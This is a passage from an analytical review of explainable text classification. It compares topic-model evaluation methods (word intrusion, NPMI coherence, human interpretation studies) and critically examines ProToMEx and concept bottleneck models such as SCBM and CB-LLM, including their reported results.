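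The topics' words may not have mattered much either. With four topics for four distinct categories, people could often answer by checking whether the bars looked alike. In a questionnaire, 83 per cent of the engineers said they paid attention to the words, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people can recognise similar documents without understanding the topics.

*Improving the TENOR of Labeling* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested supervised LDA in a more realistic task. TENOR is a tool that helps people devise labels for a collection of documents and apply them. Sixty people each spent an hour using it to label bills from the US Congress. A logistic regression learned from their labels as they added them, predicted labels for the other bills and suggested which bill to label next. Fifteen people had no topic model. The other 45 saw the bills grouped by topic, with each topic's top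 words. The topics came from LDA for 15 of them, from supervised LDA for another 15, and for the rest from a contextualised topic model, a variational autoencoder that takes in word counts and sentence vectors from a pretrained language model.

Li and colleagues compared the predicted labels with categories that political scientists had given the bills. One of their three scores was purity, the share of bills whose expert category is the most common one among bills with the same predicted label. Using any of the three topic models gave better results than using no topic model. The contextualised model came first on every score, and supervised LDA did worse than plain LDA.

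Supervised LDA probably suffered from a feedback loop. It needs a label for every bill, so the system used the classifier's predictions for bills the person had not yet labelled. If someone had created only two labels for the first 30 bills, the model fitted its topics to a crude and often wrong division of the whole collection into two groups. The classifier then used those topics as inputs. People still rated supervised LDA about as highly as the contextualised model on most questions, although they found its keywords significantly less coherent. People in the supervised LDA group also relied significantly more on the highlighted words than people in the LDA group did.

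The scores reflect more than what people learned from the word lists, because the topic shares were also inputs to the classifier. The contextualised model also came first in a simulation by Li and colleagues, in which a program applied ready-made labels and no one read any text. Nobody in the study had to predict the classifier's output, so good scores would not show that people understood it.

### Finding the odd word out

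Researchers often defend word lists on the ground that people find them readable. Word intrusion, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Reading Tea Leaves*, is the best-known test of this. The experimenter takes a topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that does not belong. For "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". The topic's score is

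model precision = (people who pick the intruder) / (all people asked).

If the topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and about one in six will be right.

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with eight people answering each question. The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA that allows topics to occur together, was usually the best at predicting the words of unseen documents. But people found its topics the hardest to understand, so a good statistical fit does not guarantee readable topics.

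One of LDA's topics contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. Such a word is a nuisance to someone exploring a newspaper archive, but it could be the most valuable word in a list that explains a classifier. The support vector machine that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME relied on "Posting", a word from message headers, to recognise posts about atheism. A faithful list for that class might read "god, atheism, belief, religion, posting", and most people would reject "posting". The list would therefore score worse on word intrusion than one that hid the classifier's flaw by leaving "posting" out.

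Chang and colleagues also devised topic intrusion, in which people see the beginning of a document with four topics and pick the one that does not fit. People found this easy for an encyclopedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for one on books, which touches on history, science and commerce. The test comes closer to how a model processes a particular text, but it still measures agreement with human judgement. A topic can be useful to a classifier even if people would never associate it with the document.

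### When coherence scores and people disagree

Word intrusion requires paid participants, so most researchers came to rely on automatic coherence scores instead. The evidence that these scores match human judgement came from older models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that claimed their neural topic models produced more coherent topics than earlier models. None had tested the claim systematically with people.

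Hoyle and colleagues then fitted LDA and two neural models to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and had at least 15 people judge each topic in a sample. One of the neural models, a variational autoencoder, scored clearly higher than the others on NPMI, the most common coherence score. People did better at word intrusion with this model's topics, but rated the words in LDA's topics as more closely related. The correlation between NPMI and the human scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

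They also estimated how often coherence scores show a significant difference that human judgements do not. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as the output of a separate model. With the most reliable score, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgements. With some others, it was nearly half. A paper may therefore report higher coherence when readers would notice no improvement.

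Three of the topics show how the measures come apart:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating, out of 3 | People who found the intruder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77 |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23 |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96 |

The first row contains abbreviations from company results, which always appear together. They score well for the same reason as CANTM's invitations to click on a link. The second row contains words from property listings. They describe that type of text accurately, and a classifier that sorts articles by newspaper section might well use them, but fewer than a quarter of people found the intruder.

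Part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliar words. People knew the words in over 90 per cent of cases for LDA and the other neural model, but in only 70 per cent for the variational autoencoder. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, the autoencoder's human scores rose substantially, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found an even sharper conflict between coherence scores and the judgements of readers who knew the subject. They fitted six topic models to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited ten philosophy students, who gave nearly 4,000 answers. Top2Vec, a model based on document vectors, had the highest coherence (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but the students were least accurate on its word intrusion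 tasks, at 69 per cent. They were most accurate on BERTopic's, at 90 per cent, although it had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62). The set-up may explain some of this conflict, because the researchers computed coherence from ten words per topic but showed the students only the top four. Some models' intruders were also closer in meaning to the topic than others', which made the task harder, but adjusting for this did not change the ranking.

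Prouteau and colleagues added a task called topic word mixing, in which students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best, with an F1 of 0.80. The task would suit class word lists, because a reader who cannot tell two lists apart cannot learn from them why a text belongs to one class rather than the other. CANTM's lists for conspiracies and virus origins, which share four words in the preprint, would be a good pair to test.

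### One list, several readings

All these measures rely on a list meaning roughly the same thing to everyone. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), Hingmire, Li and colleagues had 36 people interpret LDA topics from computational linguistics papers, US Senate speeches and online questions about software design. Each person saw the top 25 words of five topics, labelled each topic and explained the label. One Senate topic contained "freedom", "religious", "government", "war" and "cuba". One participant labelled it "Religious Freedom in American Government" and set the Cuban words aside as irrelevant. Another labelled it "Spanish-American War" and was puzzled by the religious words. GPT-3.5, already an old language model, gave this topic the highest rating on a three-point scale for how closely its words were related.

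Hingmire and colleagues attribute such differences to anchoring and adjustment, in which people form an interpretation from a few words that stand out to them and fit the remaining words to it. The order of the words and the reader's knowledge affect which ones stand out. Some participants connected a topic about Russia and Ukraine with the current war, although the researchers had told them that the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017.

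A class word list has a name at the top, which probably makes readers agree more often. Readers who start from that name also tend to find a reason for almost every word below it, as Song and colleagues did for "hot" under medical advice.

Hingmire and colleagues propose replacing coherence with user models that simulate how people with different knowledge interpret the same list. A program would pick a few salient words, find a matching Wikipedia article and then adjust the choice in light of the other words. If repeated runs led to very different articles, designers would know that the list was ambiguous. Hingmire and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, and the user models would predict how people read a list, not how a classifier uses the words.

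## Topics fitted to a finished classifier, and classifiers built on named concepts

CANTM's word lists describe the texts in each predicted class, but its classifier doesn't use them. Two newer designs address this gap. ProToMEx fits a topic model to a finished classifier's inputs and outputs without changing the classifier. Concept bottlenecks rebuild the classifier so that every prediction depends on a fixed set of named qualities, such as "insulting" or "supportive".

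### Turning decisions into documents

Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, explain classifiers of tabular data, such as loan applications. They object that SHAP and LIME score features one at a time. A bank's classifier may refuse one applicant for low income combined with high debt, and another for an unstable job history. They want each topic to capture one such combination, and proceed in four steps:

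1. Sample many inputs from the range of possible values and record the classifier's label for each.
2. For each class and each feature, divide the values found in that class into equal intervals, and rank the intervals by how many of the class's inputs fall into them.
3. Turn each input into a document. Every feature contributes a word for its interval, such as "income 20,000", and the word appears more often if the interval ranks high for the predicted class. With three levels, a common value appears three times and a rare one once. The predicted label also goes in as a word, three times.
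4. Fit LDA to these documents.

The global explanation of a class is every topic in which its label word has more than a minimal probability. If "refused" shares a topic with low income and high debt, that combination counts as one of the classifier's reasons for refusing. To explain a new decision, the program turns the applicant's values and the predicted label into a document in the same way, then uses LDA to estimate the document's topics.

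Several topics per class can separate different reasons for predicting that class, which a single list of features cannot. But because LDA groups features that occur together, a topic may include features that the classifier does not use.

### What the weighting builds in

The program could solve this problem by sampling every feature independently and evenly in the first step, so that no value would start out more common than another. A value could then be unusually frequent among the refusals only if it made refusal more likely, so ranking by frequency would also rank by influence. But many samples would be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the classifier's labels for these may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

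Georgara and colleagues, however, used held-out rows of real or artificial datasets in their experiments instead of fresh samples. This keeps the correlations but brings back the frequency problem. If most applicants have never defaulted, that value gets the highest weight in the documents of both classes, whether or not the classifier uses it.

The ranking also does not reflect the size of the differences. Suppose a feature has no effect on the classifier, and each of its ten intervals holds between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent of a class's inputs. One interval still ranks first, and its word appears three times in a document, while the word for the lowest-ranked interval appears once.

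A more basic problem is that the document for a new applicant depends on the predicted label. The label is one of the document's words and also determines the weights of its feature words, and both steer LDA towards topics that contain that label. If the classifier had given the same applicant the opposite label, the document would have been different, and the result might have been an equally sensible-looking explanation of the opposite decision.

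One could check this by leaving out the label, weighting every feature word equally, and testing the topics' fidelity as a surrogate, meaning how closely they reproduce the classifier's predictions. Georgara and colleagues instead use "fidelity" to mean the overlap between the features in their topics and those with high SHAP or LIME scores.

### Overlap and speed

The tests of the method used neural networks trained on four public datasets and nine artificial ones. A feature counted as influential if its SHAP score was more than a third of the average score. The table shows how many influential features the topics missed, and how many a random selection of the same number of features would be expected to miss. The last column is calculated from the published averages, using the larger feature count where the paper gives two.

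| Dataset (2026) | Features | Influential according to SHAP | Listed by ProToMEx | Missed by ProToMEx | Missed by a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 14 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lung cancer | 15 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Air quality | 10 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Georgara and colleagues conclude that their explanations are similar in quality to SHAP's because they usually miss fewer than three influential features. But the topics list most of the features, so missing only a few is weak evidence of similar quality. On the lung cancer data, the explanations miss fewer than three in only 19 per cent of cases. On three of the four datasets, the topics did worse than a random choice of features would, assuming that the published counts refer to distinct features.

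The results were better on artificial data. Georgara and colleagues generated each row from a known pattern pairing a combination of about half the features with a class. The topics' average similarity scores with these patterns ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the patterns describe how the data were generated, and a neural network may have learned to separate the classes in some other way.

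ProToMEx is reported to explain a decision 30 to 40 times faster than SHAP and LIME, but the published times give a factor of 19 to 30 for LIME and are inconsistent for SHAP. SHAP's listed time of 13.2 seconds for one loan decision would make ProToMEx 10,000 times faster, whereas the statement that ProToMEx saves time after 2,600 loan explanations implies a factor of nearly 40. The comparison leaves out preparation, which took two minutes for the loan data, and covers only local explanations, because ProToMEx needs to produce the global topics just once.

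All these results are for tables with at most 15 features, and applying the method to text would require changes at nearly every step. The inputs would have to come from a collection of real texts, from a language model, or from deleting words as LIME does, because random strings of words are not texts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a review containing 100 different words would become a document with 9,900 entries for absent words, so the label would hardly affect the topics. Leaving out the absent words would avoid this, but each document would then be little more than a text with its predicted label attached. LDA would find the themes of the texts and show which labels go with them, much as word counts for each predicted class do.

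### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. As Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, an encoder g turns an input x into a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and a simple predictor f, usually linear, computes the label from the scores:

label = f( g(x) ).

For an email, the concepts might include "time pressure" and "reply request". A person can read the scores, change one that looks wrong and see which label the model then gives. Most of these models need training data in which people have marked the concepts, and such data is expensive to produce for text.

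Two earlier text classifiers avoided that expense. EDUCE (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) predicts only from the presence or absence of a few concepts. It discovers these concepts itself, and readers have to infer their meaning from the passages it selects. SelfExplain (Rajagopal and colleagues, 2021) scores the phrases of a text and retrieves related phrases from the training data, but its label comes from a transformer's full representation of the text, so the phrases are not a bottleneck.

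### Predicting from adjectives

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the encoder. Its Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM) detects hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). The researchers chose well over 100 adjectives with help from social scientists, from "abusive" and "sexist" to "conciliatory" and "fact-based". For every text and adjective, the program prompts a version of Llama, an open language model, to answer whether the adjective describes the text. The score v is the probability that the answer begins with "yes". Using this probability instead of a generated answer gives the same score every time.

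A relevance gate then multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid(Wv) × v, separately for each adjective,

where W is a table of learned weights. If "insulting" has a score of 0.9 and the gate gives it 0.5, its value in z is 0.45. A small network with one hidden layer predicts the label from z. The gate and the network have only about 76,000 parameters, but every prediction also requires a language model with billions, which must process the text once for each adjective.

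An optional penalty discourages adjectives from being active in several classes. If c(i, j) is the average value in z of adjective i over the texts of class j, the penalty is

the average over adjectives i of the sum, over all pairs of classes j and k, of c(i, j) × c(i, k).

An adjective with averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in three classes contributes 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.05, or 0.41, to the penalty. One that is active in a single class contributes nothing. Halving every value in z also cuts the penalty to a quarter without separating the classes, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights. The darker, sparser charts that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues show for the penalised model may therefore partly reflect smaller values overall.

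They tested SCBM on five datasets. The table gives macro-F1 with Llama 3.1 as the encoder.

| Classifier (2025) | Offensive posts | Trolling | Hate and counter speech | Types of counter speech | Counter speech or not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on conventional word features | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.514 |
| Logistic regression on adjective scores | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
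| SCBM | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| SCBM with penalty | 0.779 | 0.683 | 0.574 | 0.610 | 0.735 | 0.676 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, fully trained | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |

SCBM did slightly better than the large transformer on two datasets and clearly worse at classifying types of counter speech, such as humour, questions and facts. For explanation, the most useful comparison is with logistic regression on the same adjective scores, which averages only 0.015 lower. Logistic regression has one weight per adjective and class, so its largest weights would show exactly how those adjectives affect the label. SCBM's explanation is much harder to read because the model adds a gate and a hidden layer.

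### Adjective profiles

SCBM's global explanation lists the adjectives with the highest average values in z for each class. On Reddit comments, the lists for hate speech begin "disrespectful, vile, controversial, sexist" without the penalty and "hateful, passive-aggressive, defamatory, skeptical" with it. The lists for counter speech and neutral speech are less clear. Without the penalty, the two classes share six of their eight top adjectives. With it, they share four, and the top three for both are "refuting", "exclusionary" and "worried".

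Like CANTM's lists, these show what is typical of a class. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also measured the adjectives' effect on predictions for two of the other datasets. They shuffled the scores of one adjective at a time among the test texts and recorded the change in macro-F1, which averaged less than 0.004. Many adjectives are near-synonyms, so the others probably make up for the one that is shuffled. Only "insulting" stood out, with a drop of 0.037 on the offensive posts. But "insulting" means almost the same as "offensive", so this explanation doesn't show why the language model found a post insulting.

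Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues compare SCBM's adjectives with the words LIME highlights in a few comments and find the adjectives easier to verify. They question some of the highlighted words, such as "is" and "you". However, they applied LIME to XLM-RoBERTa, so the two explanations concern different classifiers. XLM-RoBERTa may have relied on "is", in which case highlighting it was correct. A fair comparison would apply LIME to SCBM as a whole and show which words change the adjective scores. This would be slow because every adjective must be scored again for each altered copy of a comment.

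In a small study of plausibility, 15 colleagues who had not worked on the project each judged the top five adjectives for eight predictions. They rated 42 per cent of the adjectives relevant, 30 per cent possibly relevant and 28 per cent irrelevant. The share rated relevant was 62 per cent for replies that state facts but 25 per cent for replies that ask questions.

### Do the scores mean what the adjectives say?

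By design, the classifier uses the adjective scores to make its prediction, but it is uncertain whether a high score for "sarcastic" means that the text is sarcastic.

One experiment suggests that the scores only loosely reflect what the adjectives mean. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a definition of each adjective to the question. If the scores already reflected those definitions, they should have changed little, but the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on the other. Changing the expert role in the prompt, such as from psychologist to linguist, changed the scores much less, with an average correlation of about 0.9. With definitions, macro-F1 hardly changed on the offensive posts (0.778 against 0.781), though it fell from 0.739 to 0.702 on the other dataset. So the classifier could predict offensiveness about equally well from two rather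 different sets of scores for the same adjectives.

The scores can also describe the wrong text. For one abusive comment, the top adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which fit the post the commenter was replying to better than the comment.

Researchers call a related problem leakage. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept score leaks information about the task when

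I(score, label) > I(true value of the concept, label),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that two comments are both free of sarcasm, but Llama gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.12 for the hostile one and 0.08 for the friendly one. The classifier can use this difference to detect hostility, and a reader would think that it had responded to sarcasm.

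*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage. It starts with the concepts least related to the label and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better, they leak. Applying this test to SCBM would require people to judge which adjectives fit several hundred texts. A low leakage score also does not show that a classifier uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an image classifier called ECBM had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

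Human judgements would also be uncertain for many comments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators. In the studies with more reliable annotation, the models' average agreement with a third person was about 0.89 on texts that two other people had labelled alike, and 0.66 on texts those two had labelled differently. Adjective scores are therefore likely to be least dependable for borderline comments, where a moderator would most want an explanation.

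### Concepts corrected with the answer

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB-LLM, which is trained on concept scores that leak the class label. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a separate model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. The researchers then "correct" the scores by setting a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text's true label. A negative review that praises the food therefore gets a zero for "amazing flavors", and the network learns to reproduce such scores.

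The correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, slightly above an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Some of this gain probably comes from training the concept layer to encode the label itself. The correction makes mixed reviews look one-sided, so the concept scores describe the text less accurately even though they predict its class better.

Sun and colleagues also asked people whether the texts with the highest scores for a concept matched its name. CB-LLM's average rating was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a version in which Llama 3 had labelled the concepts on 1,000 texts per dataset. The low rating is a reason for caution about models that rely on a language model's concept labels, although this may apply less to SCBM, which uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels and has simpler adjectives as concepts. The high rating is weaker evidence than it seems, because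 the correction makes it likely that the top texts at least belong to the right class. It also covers only those top texts, while the classifier uses the scores of all texts.

### Switching concepts off

Because the predictor works from the concepts, researchers can remove one and see how predictions change without damaging the text. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in CB-LLM, 2,726 Yelp test reviews changed from negative to positive, which is direct evidence that the concept influenced those predictions. A second language model found that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79 per cent, complained about prices, which supports the concept's name. For the other 564, the concept's score may have reflected general dissatisfaction. It would help to know how many reviews that complain about prices kept their label.

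In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) let the classifier learn its own concepts at several layers of a transformer, then used a language model to name them from typical phrases. To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, they switched off the ten that most supported a prediction. On toxic comments, this lowered the predicted probability by 0.347, compared with 0.003 when they switched off ten at random. F1 for toxicity was 0.708, close to the 0.716 of an ordinary classifier.

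Such a gap is easy to produce because the researchers chose the ten concepts for their contribution to the prediction, while most concepts are inactive in any one comment. On an emotion recognition task, a version trained without any of the special terms for shaping concepts had a larger gap (0.368) than the full model (0.282). Ranjbar and colleagues say that the test measures reliance and doesn't show that a concept means what its name suggests.

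In their most informative test, the researchers also changed the words, replacing the identity group named in a comment and measuring how far the classifier's raw toxicity score moved. After they trained a small set of multipliers on the concepts, the average shift fell from 0.448 to 0.236, while F1 fell by about one point. Much of the response to group names evidently passed through the concepts, and the researchers could weaken it without retraining the transformer.

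Bogani and colleagues tested whether named concepts help people by having 363 participants sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent with help from a model based on six concepts. The model classified eight of each participant's ten emails correctly. Participants who saw only its label were right 81 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the concepts 83 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the emails the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the others. The concepts seem to have made it easier to reject a wrong prediction.

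Letting participants edit the concepts did not further improve their accuracy on the emails. They judged 82 per cent of emails correctly when they had changed a concept and 83 per cent when they had not, and more than a third of participants never changed one. In a second study, on telling two species of sparrow apart, accuracy was 88 per cent when people had edited a concept and 79 per cent when they had not. Bogani and colleagues point out that people can agree more easily on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email conveys "time pressure". Most of SCBM's adjectives are closer to the email example.
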